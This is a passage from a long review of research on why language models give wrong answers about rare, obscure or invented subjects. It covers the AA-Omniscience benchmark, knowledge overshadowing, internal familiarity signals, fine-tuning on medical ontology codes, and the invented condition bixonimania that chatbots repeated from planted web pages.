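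### Real but obscure artworks and papers

Fan and colleagues mainly tested models in long conversations about law, medicine, research and programming, and found high error rates. They could not tell whether the models were inventing things or failing to give precise answers about real but obscure things, so they ran a smaller experiment with 350 short questions.

Of the 350 questions, 200 allow a direct comparison between real and invented items. The researchers wrote 50 questions about real artworks by lesser-known artists in local galleries, 50 about invented artworks, 50 about real papers with fewer than 50 citations, and 50 about invented papers. They used the same question templates for the real and invented items. One question asked for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar. Another asked which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", which does not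 exist. The other 150 questions covered geography, history and science, and mixed obscure facts with invented ones.

For both artworks and papers, models hallucinated more about the real items and abstained more on the invented ones. This is striking because models that guessed equally often in both cases would have made more errors on the invented items, since any specific answer about an invented item is wrong, while a guess about a real one can be correct.

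Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves some traces in the training data, enough to make an answer seem possible but too few to supply it. An invented item leaves none. PhantomBench gives this some support. Models hallucinated more about invented terms that resembled the real terms they came from, or whose word sequence a language model assigned a higher probability. The correlations were only about 0.2, so resemblance explains little of why models answer some invented terms and not others.

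The experiment used only 50 questions of each kind, so a few odd items could affect the result. The invented questions may also have been easy to spot, because invented titles can share the style of whoever or whatever wrote them, while real obscure titles come from many authors.

Medical codes resemble the real artworks more than the invented ones. The name of the medical sign is familiar, so little in the question suggests that the code doesn't exist, but the model still has to guess the digits.

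The programming questions in the main test also provide evidence about real but less familiar subjects. Fan and colleagues counted replies that used at least one package, function or argument that does not exist, a rare direct measure of fabricated labels. GPT-5.2 without reasoning did this in 44 per cent of its replies about Elixir, a programming language with relatively few users, and in 23 per cent of those about Python, one of the most popular. The rates were 83 and 49 per cent for DeepSeek-Chat, but 23 and 20 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Another model graded the replies using web search, which may have exaggerated the difference if Python functions were easier to confirm than Elixir ones.

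### Whether invented terms can stand in for rare ones

Jung and Gonen argue that invented terms can serve as a proxy for rare ones. They compared how often models abstained on questions about invented terms and names with how often they abstained on rare real ones, which occur no more than 15 times in Dolma. Across 64 settings (eight models, four kinds of question, and either terms or names), the correlation between the two rates was 0.777. The correlation between the rates for invented and common items was only 0.306.

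This correlation is compatible with the finding that models behave differently with obscure and invented artworks, because two rates can rise and fall together without being equal. Suppose four models abstain on 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent of invented terms, and on 60, 50, 40 and 30 per cent of rare ones. The correlation is a perfect 1, yet every model abstains 30 points less often on the rare terms.

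For rare terms, Jung and Gonen recorded only whether the model abstained, not whether its answers were right, so their correlation concerns how often models answer. Fan and colleagues also counted errors.

The proxy argument also concerns how models abstain, which they can do by expressing uncertainty, suggesting another term, or asking for context. Jung and Gonen compared the mix of these responses using a measure that runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The median difference was 0.09 between invented and rare items and 0.43 between invented and common ones. The comparison excludes answers that did not abstain, so it does not measure how many there were.

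The 64 settings are also not fully independent, because each of the eight models appears in eight of them. A generally cautious model abstains more often on both invented and rare terms, which is enough to produce a correlation. The weaker correlation with common terms suggests that general caution isn't the only cause, but many models seldom abstain on common terms, which leaves little variation to correlate.

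The type of question also explains why Fan and colleagues report that models tend to abstain on invented items, while Gemini 3.6 Flash explained 42 per cent of invented terms. Fan and colleagues asked for precise details, such as a paper's authors or an artwork's dimensions. Those questions are more like PhantomBench's date questions, on which Gemini 3.6 Flash abstained 86 per cent of the time.

Invented terms are therefore reasonable for comparing models or ways of asking questions, since a model that explains many invented terms will probably also answer readily about rare ones. They are a poor guide to the error rate on a real obscure subject. Where the answer is an arbitrary detail such as a code, the experiment with artworks and papers suggests that the error rate for invented items underestimates the rate for real ones.

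### Specialist questions with a penalty for wrong answers

Tests of real specialist facts can also reward abstention if wrong answers lose points. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced such a test for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and social sciences, and science and engineering. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. Models answer from memory and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

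Some of the questions ask for labels. One wants the abbreviation for a tool used in a framework for analysing institutions, and the right answer is NAS, for "network of action situations". The score is

net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

so a program that always abstains scores 0. The test also reports a hallucination rate with an unusual denominator. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those it left unanswered or got partly right. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one.

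The grading does not count names that follow an admission of ignorance. The grader's instructions class one such reply as unanswered even though it suggests two philosophers who might have proposed a certain thought experiment. As in PhantomBench, an answer can count as an abstention and still give the user a wrong name.

Only three of the first 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8. GPT-5 answered more questions correctly (39 per cent against 36 per cent), but its hallucination rate of 81 per cent put it below zero. Later models answered more questions correctly, with GPT-5.5 reaching 57 per cent on Artificial Analysis' original questions.

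A harder version followed in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 3,000 questions and omits those that had become too easy, so its scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79 per cent. The difference between the two figures means that about 12 per cent of its answers were wrong. The remaining 9 per cent or so were partly right or unanswered.

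Claude Fable 5.2's hallucination rate must therefore be about 12/21, or 57 per cent, although rounding in the published figures means it could be from 51 to 63 per cent. The same calculation gives about 49 per cent for Claude 4.1 Opus on the original questions. The newer model answers far more questions correctly, but there is no sign that it abstains more often on those it can't answer correctly. Its net score also depends on the penalty for wrong answers, and would fall below zero if each one deducted about seven points instead of one.

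Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have much lower hallucination rates, at 4 per cent each. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, comes next at 8 per cent, so a low rate does not require much knowledge. In the original test, Jackson and colleagues similarly found that among open models, accuracy rose with size, but larger models did not consistently hallucinate less.

For a thinly covered subject, the hallucination rate is probably more informative than the net score. A model that knows only 10 of 100 labels in a small field would give about 51 wrong labels at a hallucination rate of 57 per cent, and about four at a rate of 4 per cent. This assumes that the model abstains as often in an unfamiliar field as in the subjects tested, but the experiment with artworks and papers suggests that abstention depends on how familiar the question seems.

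The best model varied by subject in the original test. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science and engineering. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science and engineering but sixteenth overall. Artificial Analysis still compares models within each subject, on a colour scale from the subject's worst score to its best, so readers can see which model does best in law but not whether models make more errors in law than in medicine. Jackson and colleagues chose the subjects for their economic importance and drew many of the sources from English-speaking countries, so even the hardest questions belong to fields with a large literature.

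## Experiments that change the training data or examine the model's internal workings

Researchers can test whether rarity itself causes errors by training a model on text in which they control how often each fact appears. They can also alter a model's internal activity while it answers and see whether the answer changes. Both methods can establish a cause in the model studied, but nearly all of these models are small, and much of the training text is artificial.

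The experiments also provide evidence about why a wrong label may come from a better-known subject, which neither the mathematical arguments nor the counts could explain.

### How a common answer displaces a rare one

The main candidate explanation is knowledge overshadowing, in which a frequent association displaces a rarer one that shares part of its context. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term for cases where a model neglects some of a question's conditions. In a later example, the chatbot Qwen was asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning. It named Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian, because "machine learning" outweighed "African" in the question.

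In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by controlling the training text. Each statement had a part shared with other statements, a part that distinguished it, and an answer. One set contained six invented facts, all beginning "Where was this event location?" Five described different events and gave the answer "Dubai". The sixth described the company Majorette moving its headquarters and gave "Istanbul". Models trained on such sets tended to answer "Dubai" whatever the event, although no training statement linked Dubai to Majorette.

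For the main experiment, the researchers replaced the words with random tokens and trained models from scratch, so that nothing learned earlier could interfere. The common answer appeared between 2 and 100 times as often as the rare one. They measured overshadowing with a relative rate:

R = share of rare prompts that get the common answer / share of common prompts that get the common answer

If a model gives the common answer to 45 per cent of the rare prompts and 90 per cent of the common ones, R is 50 per cent. Dividing by the rate on common prompts adjusts for models that have not fully learned the common answer.

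R rose with the logarithm of the popularity ratio P:

R = α × log(P/P₀)

Here α and P₀ are constants fitted to the results, so each doubling of P adds the same number of percentage points. R also rose with the length of the whole prompt relative to its distinguishing part, and with model size.

This law can hold only over a limited range. Suppose R is 20 per cent at a ratio of 2:1 and 80 per cent at 100:1. Each doubling of the ratio then adds about 10.6 points, and R passes 100 per cent before the ratio reaches 400:1, which is impossible if the model always gives the common answer to the common prompts. A well-known disease may have thousands of times as much text written about it as one described in two case reports, so the formula can't give an error rate for that comparison.

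Zhang and colleagues then used the law to predict errors in models fine-tuned on readable sentences. On average, the predictions were off by 8.0 per cent of the actual rate, which would be 4 percentage points for an actual rate of 50 per cent. This is a good result, but the researchers had built the same structure into the sentences, and they acknowledge that they cannot measure popularity precisely in ordinary text.

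The evidence from ordinary text consists of five prompts to OLMo, an open model whose training collection, Dolma, is public. Each answer failed to reflect a condition in the prompt that had a more frequent counterpart in Dolma. When asked who was not a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, the model named Albert Einstein. The more frequent association was only about 1.6 times as common in that case, so overshadowing may not need a large imbalance. But five selected prompts can't show how often overshadowing happens.

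### From catathrenia to catatonia

When a user asks for the types of catathrenia (groaning in sleep), only the name distinguishes the question from ones about the types of other conditions. If the model gives the name too little weight, its reply will follow the most common answer to that kind of question. Far more text exists about catatonia than about catathrenia, so the model lists the types of catatonia instead of using whatever it has stored about catathrenia.

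However, diabetes has far more text than either. If only the wording of the question mattered, the model should reply "type 1 and type 2". For it to give catatonia's category names instead, the resemblance between the two names must also matter, perhaps because the tokenizer gives them some of the same pieces. The experiments with random tokens could not test this, because random tokens do not resemble one another the way related names do.

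The closest real case in the work of Zhang and colleagues involves a paper called *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote it, the model answered "Kaplan", who wrote a much better-known paper on scaling laws. The right answer was Yi Tay. The title of Tay's paper contains the phrase "scaling laws", which is also the phrase that identifies Kaplan's. A chatbot could transfer a category name from one subject to another in the same way, but this is one example with no comparison question.

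The overshadowing explanation also requires the model to have learned a rarer answer. If no source divides catathrenia into types, there is no rarer answer to displace, and the popularity ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero. The model would then be filling a gap, as it would with a random guess, but with types borrowed from a neighbouring subject, catatonia.

### Recovering the displaced answer

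If a model has stored the rare answer but a common one outweighs it, reducing the weight of the common answer should bring the rare one back. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a method called CoDA. It deletes words from the question one at a time to find a word that the model is neglecting. It then compares the probability of each possible answer with and without that word:

score = log P(answer | full question) − log P(answer | question without the neglected word)

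Suppose the model gives catatonia's types a probability of 60 per cent whether or not the question includes "catathrenia", and gives the right answer 10 per cent with the name and 1 per cent without it. The right answer scores higher, at log (10/1) = log 10, than the wrong one, at log (60/60) = 0.

On the researchers' own questions about when events took place, CoDA raised accuracy from 41.4 to 65.0 per cent for Llama 2 7B and from 39.5 to 61.2 per cent for Mistral 7B. CoDA therefore recovered some of the displaced answers. On TriviaQA, a test of ordinary trivia, Llama's accuracy rose only from 56.0 to 56.3 per cent. Either overshadowing causes few of the errors on such questions, or CoDA fails to correct it there.

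### Overshadowing at different stages of training

In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) repeated the random-token experiment with four Pythia models, the largest with 2.8 billion weights, and measured overshadowing after every pass through the training data. In many set-ups, the rate rose to nearly 100 per cent early in training, when the models gave the common answer to almost every rare prompt. It later fell to zero as they learned the exceptions.

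Huang and colleagues attribute this to how training distributes its corrections. At first, common associations account for most of the prediction error, so training mainly improves those. Once the model has learned them, the rare associations make up a larger share of the remaining error, so they receive more of the correction.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, larger models began to overshadow sooner but also recovered sooner, so which of two models overshadows more could depend on when during training someone tests them. This qualifies the finding that larger models overshadow more. The results are still hard to reconcile fully, because Zhang and colleagues report training their models to convergence.

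More training data slowed the recovery. A commercial model is trained on an enormous, varied collection in which a niche fact may appear only a few times, whereas the small models were trained on every rare association again in each pass. Huang and colleagues suggest that overshadowing persists in large models because training doesn't sufficiently correct their errors on rare facts. That is plausible, but they did not test it on a commercial model.

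### Popular wrong answers in multiple-choice questions

Nobody outside the developers can retrain a commercial chatbot, but anyone can change the alternatives in a question. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, kept each question and its right answer fixed and varied the popularity of the three wrong options, using Wikipedia page views as the measure. These are the shares of right answers on 874 questions that require combining several facts:

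| Model | Wrong options less popular than the right one | Random wrong options | Wrong options more popular than the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 67.3% | 65.1% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.6% | 62.8% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9% | 44.9% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.0% | 29.3% | 33.6% |

The two stronger models, both from 2025, scored about 6 or 7 points lower when the wrong options were popular than when they were random. The two small models did no worse with popular options, and Gemma did slightly better. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a famous name with little connection to the question can be easy to rule out. Larger models therefore favour popular names, but the effect is modest and depends on the alternatives.

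(The paper also reports strong correlations between choosing a popular option and being wrong. Where every wrong option is more popular than the right one, the design of the question largely produces that correlation.)

The models were also poor at rejecting all the named options. When "None of the above" was the correct answer, 22 open models chose it only 11 per cent of the time on average, and the most popular name 34 per cent.

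Experiments have demonstrated overshadowing in small models, and it is a reasonable explanation for some off-topic labels, but nobody has yet shown how many it causes. To find out, researchers could train models on pairs of invented conditions, varying how often the better-known one appears in the training data and how similar the two names are.

### Signals that distinguish known names from unknown ones

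A chatbot could avoid many wrong labels by abstaining when a name is unfamiliar. Researchers can find signals of familiarity in language models by examining how a model represents a name while processing it.

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which successive layers update. A sparse autoencoder is a separate program that breaks this list into a few patterns from a large learned dictionary. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong.

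One pattern was active almost only on known names, and another almost only on unknown ones. The first responded to the film "12 Angry Men" and the song "Yellow Submarine", and the second to "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The same two patterns distinguished known from unknown names for all four kinds of name. They were present before the developers fine-tuned the models as chatbots, so fine-tuning may have adapted them to control when the models decline to answer.

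The researchers then changed the signals in the chatbot version of Gemma 2 2B while it responded to 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" signal made it decline to answer almost every time. Removing the model's ability to produce that signal made it decline much less often, and strengthening the "known" signal made it decline slightly less often. In one example, the unaltered model declined to answer a question about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, but it invented an answer with a stronger "known" signal.

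*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude. The model refuses by default, and signals for known names suppress the refusal. If these signals activate for a name the model has stored little about, they can remove the refusal without supplying an answer.

The familiarity signals may also affect recall. Ferrando and colleagues examined attention, the mechanism by which a model carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Strengthening the "unknown" signal reduced attention to the name, even for known names. A model that fails to recognise a name could therefore have trouble retrieving stored facts about it.

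### Changing the signals by realistic amounts

To change Gemma's answers, Ferrando and colleagues had to increase the signals by an amount about twice the size of the model's entire existing activity at that point. A change that large may produce effects that never arise in normal use, so Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the signals at values that occur naturally.

They paired questions about known and unknown names and copied the value of a signal from one question into the other. They then calculated

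share transferred = change in abstention after copying / natural difference in abstention

Suppose a model abstains on 10 per cent of questions about known names and 60 per cent of those about unknown names, a gap of 50 percentage points. If copying the "unknown" signal into the first group raises its abstention rate to 13 per cent, the copying has closed 3 of those 50 points, or 6 per cent of the gap.

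Che and Li reproduced the earlier results in Gemma 2 2B, where the two familiarity signals separated known from unknown names and pushing them strongly made the model abstain. But copying the signals' natural values transferred only a small fraction of the difference. The same method worked on a signal for refusing instructions, which shows that it can detect an effect. The familiarity signals therefore seem to reflect whether Gemma recognises a name without being the main reason why it answers.

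Familiarity may instead be spread over many patterns. Che and Li also tested the average difference in activity between known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying this broader signal into questions about known names strongly affected abstention, but removing it from questions about unknown names had little effect. In Gemma, removal had the stronger effect. Che and Li also cite Vicentino's (2026) replication on a Qwen model, in which changing a single signal did not improve calibration and removing several increased hallucination.

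Other work suggests that a model can recognise an invented name and still not abstain. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes an internal signal that perfectly separated invented from real names but pushed the output towards fabrication. When asked for the capital of "Norlandia", the model was about 99 per cent likely to begin its reply with "Nor", copied from the question. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) tested a related signal in 16 models and found that strengthening it reduced hallucination least on factual questions.

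*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked several models about people of varying fame. Some models often declined to answer about little-known people, while others always wrote a confident biography.

### Why half-familiar names are risky

A somewhat familiar name may be enough to stop a model from declining to answer, even when the model lacks the requested detail. This fits Fan and colleagues' explanation for their results on obscure and invented artworks.

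The main experiments provide little evidence about this case. Ferrando and colleagues discarded every name on which a model got some facts right but fell short of their threshold for "known". They therefore found signals that separate known names from unknown ones, but did not measure what happens in between.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that familiarity is a matter of degree. Gemma 4 12B declined to answer questions about seven well-known athletes, mostly those who registered as less familiar in its internal activity. Pushing this signal towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals on well-known names from 24 to 100 per cent, and pushing it the other way eliminated refusals on unknown and invented names. As with the earlier experiments, a strong push does not show how much the model relies on the signal in normal use.

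A test with known answers would be more direct. *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, from the German infection research centre HZI, describes a suitable design. It combines real and invented genus and species names, so some bacteria have a real genus but an invented species. The model answers the same questions about every name, and evaluators record whether it gives concrete details, hedges or admits that it has no information.

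Rare names for familiar things present the opposite problem. Che and Li asked Gemma about the same person or thing under a common name and a rare alias, and it was more accurate with the common name. Copying the "known" signal from the common name into the question with the alias did not recover that advantage, so making a name seem familiar is evidently not enough to connect it with the stored facts. Users may get more accurate answers by using the common name, if there is one.

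Medical codes may be the clearest case of a familiar name with a missing detail. If the name of a sign such as tremor stops the model from declining to answer, the model will produce digits for a code it has not memorized. This is an inference from experiments on players, films and athletes, none of which tested codes.

### Training a model on the missing codes

If a model gets codes wrong because they were rare in its training data, training it on those codes should help. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Reframing ontology fact acquisition during large language model fine-tuning*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned one version on 800 Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) terms and their codes. For the Gene Ontology, they trained on 401 terms and withheld another 401 with similar article counts and starting accuracy. They put each term in five differently worded questions and trained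 on the full set 20 times.

| Codes | Right before training | Right after 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| HPO, in the training set | 1.1% | 71.9% |
| GO, in the training set | 5.2% | 61.8% |
| GO, withheld | 5.7% | 11.2% |

Comparing trained and withheld GO codes provides strong evidence that exposure to a code causes the improvement, because the two groups were otherwise alike.

The final column probably overstates what the finished model could recall, because the paper also gives the same percentages as cumulative totals, which count a code from the first time the model gets it right. For the withheld codes, the 45 right answers equal the 23 the model got right at the start plus the 22 it first got right later, with no deduction for codes it went on to get wrong.

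Training also took 100 presentations of each code (five questions over 20 passes), whereas the average HPO code appears in about one article in PubMed Central. Fine-tuning and pretraining differ too much to compare these numbers directly, but one appearance is very little by this standard.

Of the 378 withheld codes that the model got wrong at the start, it got 22 (5.8 per cent) right at some point. So low a rate is to be expected for arbitrary codes, because a model has to memorise them one by one. Descriptive category names might transfer better, but the experiment did not include any.

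### Codes that appear only in repeated samples

Before training, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also asked the model for each code 50 times at a raised temperature. If the right code appeared at least once, they classed it as latent knowledge, meaning the model had some trace of the code but did not normally produce it.

The model learned these latent HPO codes after an average of 2.9 passes, compared with 11.4 for the others. By the end of training, it had produced 98.4 per cent of them correctly at least once, compared with 69.7 per cent of the rest. After allowing for article counts and how often curators used the term, latent codes were still about 2.6 times as likely as the others to be learned in any given pass. The number of articles containing the term's name made no difference, consistent with the earlier findings.

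The model probably retrieved most of the 22 withheld codes that emerged, rather than learning them. Latent codes in the withheld group became correct at about 14 times the rate of the others. With so few cases, the true ratio could plausibly be from 5 to 44.

A correct code among 50 samples is unlikely to be luck. With about 19,000 HPO codes to choose from, 50 random guesses would include the right one about once in 380 attempts. Failure to find a code is less informative. If a model gives the right code a probability of p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once is

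1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

The test has a 92 per cent chance of detecting a trace when p is 5 per cent. The chance falls to 39 per cent when p is 1 per cent and to only 5 per cent when p is 0.1 per cent, so the test misses many weak traces.

Even so, latent HPO codes seem to have been rare. Judging by the shares learned in the two groups, only about 7 per cent of the codes the model initially got wrong had appeared in its samples. This resembles WikiProfile's finding that small models lack many facts altogether. It remains unclear whether larger models have stored more codes than they produce.

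*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked for missing answers by ranking every possible next token by probability. When Mistral 7B and Qwen 8B models made confident errors on common facts, the right token had a median rank of 5 or 6. On obscure facts, the median was between 16 and 42, and more than 34 per cent of the right tokens ranked outside the top 100. Asking again may therefore recover a common fact but will often fail for an obscure one. A user given 50 different codes also can't tell which is right without checking them against a list.

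### New names that a model did not learn

Porwal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, obtained much worse results with names of software functions. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, on 1,260 questions and answers about a software library called Lamini. They then ran a series of tests on 39 function names that were new to the model, and only names that passed one test went on to the next. Some names, such as "add_data", reveal what the function does, while others, such as "test_cache", reveal little.

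| Test | Purpose clear from the name | Purpose unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Names tested | 23 | 16 |
| Model described the function correctly | 20 | 3 |
| Model named the function when given its task | 9 | 0 |
| Model picked the name from five similar ones | 1 | 0 |

The later tests suggest that the model had inferred the meanings of the descriptive names from the words in them, although the first test alone would suggest that it had learned most of the names. Asking a chatbot to explain "obstructive subtype" could mislead a tester in the same way, because a model that explains a name well may still be unable to supply it when needed.

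These results are compatible with the success with medical codes, because Porwal and colleagues made only four passes through the data and did not present each name in several wordings. Their model was also older, and 16 opaque names are too few for a reliable percentage. Together, the two experiments suggest that training a model on some specialist documents may teach it the style of a field well before it learns the field's labels.

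### What training on rare facts can damage

Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can also make other answers worse. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi summarise a 2024 finding by Ghosal and colleagues that training on facts a model has stored poorly can encourage shortcuts and reduce factual accuracy. For example, the model might answer from the form of a question and neglect its subject, which would look much like overshadowing. Ghosal and colleagues also found that training on well-known facts could improve answers about less popular ones.

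In the experiment with medical codes, Llama 3.1 8B got 44 of the GO codes right before fine-tuning, but got 24 of those wrong at least once during training. Only about 10 per cent of the codes it lost were in the training set, compared with 83 per cent of those it kept. The number of codes is small, and Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi did not track whether the model later recovered any lost codes.

*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found that after training on neighbouring facts, models were more likely to get a previously correct answer wrong if it concerned a highly connected person, place or thing. Developers can reduce forgetting by including facts the model already knows in the new training data, but the benefit depends on which facts they choose. Developers of a specialist chatbot therefore need to check the common labels it already had right as well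 as the rare ones it has just learned.

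## Chatbots that search the web when only a few pages exist

Developers can let a chatbot look up a missing label instead of training the model on it. The model writes a search query, and a search engine returns titles, addresses and short extracts. The system may also open some of the pages and add passages from them to the prompt. The model then writes its reply as a continuation of text that includes other people's sentences on the subject. If one of those sentences gives the code for "vascular dilatation", the model is much more likely to produce the right digits, even if it never memorised them.

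Web search works very well for well-documented facts. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1 per cent on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with thinking and web search. The smaller GPT-5-mini, without web search, scored about 22 per cent.

### No pages, a few pages and many pages

When no page mentions a term, a search engine often returns the closest matches instead of an empty list. A search for a type of catathrenia that nobody has described might return pages about catatonia. The chatbot's prompt then contains accurate text on the wrong subject, so searching could make an off-topic label more likely. A lack of relevant results is a good reason to abstain. However, the models that de Almeida and colleagues tested on primary-care codes seldom returned an empty answer, even when no code fitted.

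Search helps most when only a few pages exist, because the model probably hasn't memorised the category name and a single page can supply it. But the reply then depends on whether that page is right.

When a search finds many pages, the model can compare them. Suppose each page has a 10 per cent chance of giving a wrong label, and the model adopts the label found on most of the pages. If it reads one page, it will be wrong 10 per cent of the time. If it reads five and their errors are independent, the chance that most of them are wrong is less than 1 per cent. But if all five copied the label from the same article, the risk is 10 per cent again. Small fields are prone to this, since later authors may all rely on the one article that proposed a classification.

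False pages also have more influence on a thinly documented subject. Three false pages would outnumber two genuine case reports, but would hardly matter among thousands of pages about diabetes.

### An invented eye condition

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted to show students how text on the web ends up in chatbots' answers. She published pages about the invented condition, unlike Jung and Gonen, who chose invented terms that appeared nowhere in a large text collection.

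The first was a blog post in March 2024. Two preprints, papers posted online before peer review, followed on 26 April and 6 May. They described a rare condition in which blue light turns the eyelids pink.

Both preprints contained obvious clues that they were fake. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) reported 92 per cent accuracy and added that "this entire paper is made up". It also thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of a laboratory on the USS Enterprise. *Bixonimania* (2024) reported recruiting "fifty made-up individuals" and named the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation as a funder. Some errors required more knowledge to spot. The "blue light" had wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green, yellow and red light. The participants had Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z, but the Fitzpatrick scale runs from I to VI.

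Chatbots soon described the condition as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* relays several replies from April 2024, which the journal Nature had reported. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that excessive exposure to blue light caused it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit the condition. Some questions named bixonimania, while others mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light.

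Osmanovic Thunström also described the symptoms alone. The chatbot first suggested more common explanations, such as conjunctivitis and allergies. It mentioned bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and said she spent a lot of time in front of screens.

The term appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, Cureus, in November 2024. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reported on 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes. It divided the condition into constitutional, post-inflammatory, vascular and shadow types, and described bixonimania, an invented name, as "an emerging form" of it linked to blue light. The claim fitted the study's data, in which patients with more severe pigmentation spent more time on screens. It isn't known whether the researchers found the term through a chatbot, a search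 engine or another paper.

Osmanovic Thunström believes this citation made chatbots more likely to treat the condition as real. That is plausible, but she gives no comparison of answers before and after the citation appeared.

Cureus retracted the article on 30 March 2026, and Nature published its report on the experiment on 7 April. On 10 April the preprint server withdrew the second preprint, by the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), for "fabricated and non-authentic content". Several chatbots began giving corrected answers after Nature's report.

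### Training or live search

Developers might have included the false pages in a model's training data, or the chatbot might have found them by searching the web while it answered. Osmanovic Thunström stresses Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training, but also notes that chatbots take in live information from the internet.

The replies of April 2024 are much more likely to have come from live search than from training data. Developers normally finish collecting training text months before they release a model, and the first page about bixonimania was only weeks old. Copilot was also part of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The first preprint did not appear until 26 April, so some of these replies may have relied on blog posts alone.

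Some replies may have used none of these pages. A model could call almost any unfamiliar condition "intriguing and relatively rare", and it could have mentioned blue light because the question did. The strongest evidence that the pages influenced chatbots is that chatbots named bixonimania to users who had described only their symptoms. A model is very unlikely to invent the same unusual word by chance, so the word must have come from the false pages or from something that repeated them.

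By 2025 a model could have learned the term in training, found it in a search, or both. A tester could separate these routes by asking the same questions with search switched off, and by comparing models whose training data ended before and after March 2024. If a model without search named bixonimania from the symptoms, it must have learned the word in training. Neither magazine reports such a comparison.

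The chatbots repeated this label from a false source, so better recall would not have prevented the error. A grader who only checked whether a cited page contained the word would have accepted the answer. A chatbot could also invent details of its own. The second preprint captions a photograph "Stage 4 Bixonimania", but its text describes no stages, so a chatbot that listed all four would have to make up the other three.

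### A technique that never existed

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory technique but means nothing. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that a Russian chemist noticed it in a paper in 2022. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates suspect papers, traced it to a 1959 article printed in two columns. "Vegetative" appeared in the left column opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, and software that read straight across the page would have joined them.

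*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) identifies two articles from the 1950s in which digitisation produced the phrase. It also describes an independent origin in two Iranian papers, which used the phrase in English captions and abstracts in 2017 and 2019, probably because of a translation error. Scanning electron microscopy is a common technique, and the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

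Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", but the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The phrase persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. In one test of GPT-3.5, the phrase was 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative. After comparing what is known about the models' training data, the researchers concluded that the phrase most likely came from Common Crawl.

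These tests provide the evidence about training that is missing for bixonimania, because the models complete snippets without searching the web. But they don't fully establish where the models learned the phrase. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2, so GPT-2 might have failed to memorise the phrase even if it was in the training data. Snippets from the original papers are also a strong cue, like the passages Calderon and colleagues used to test whether a model had stored a fact. A model that completes a snippet might never use the phrase in an ordinary answer.

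Language models can't have started the error, since the papers from 2017 and 2019 are older than GPT-3. They may have helped it spread, though. The phrase became more common in the 2020s, and by April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers that contained it.

One of those papers appeared in an Elsevier journal, and Elsevier at first defended the wording. The editor accepted it as a short form of "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the sample was bacterial cellulose. Elsevier later issued a correction. Like "levamisole dermatitis", the phrase is easy to defend because its words suggest a meaning.

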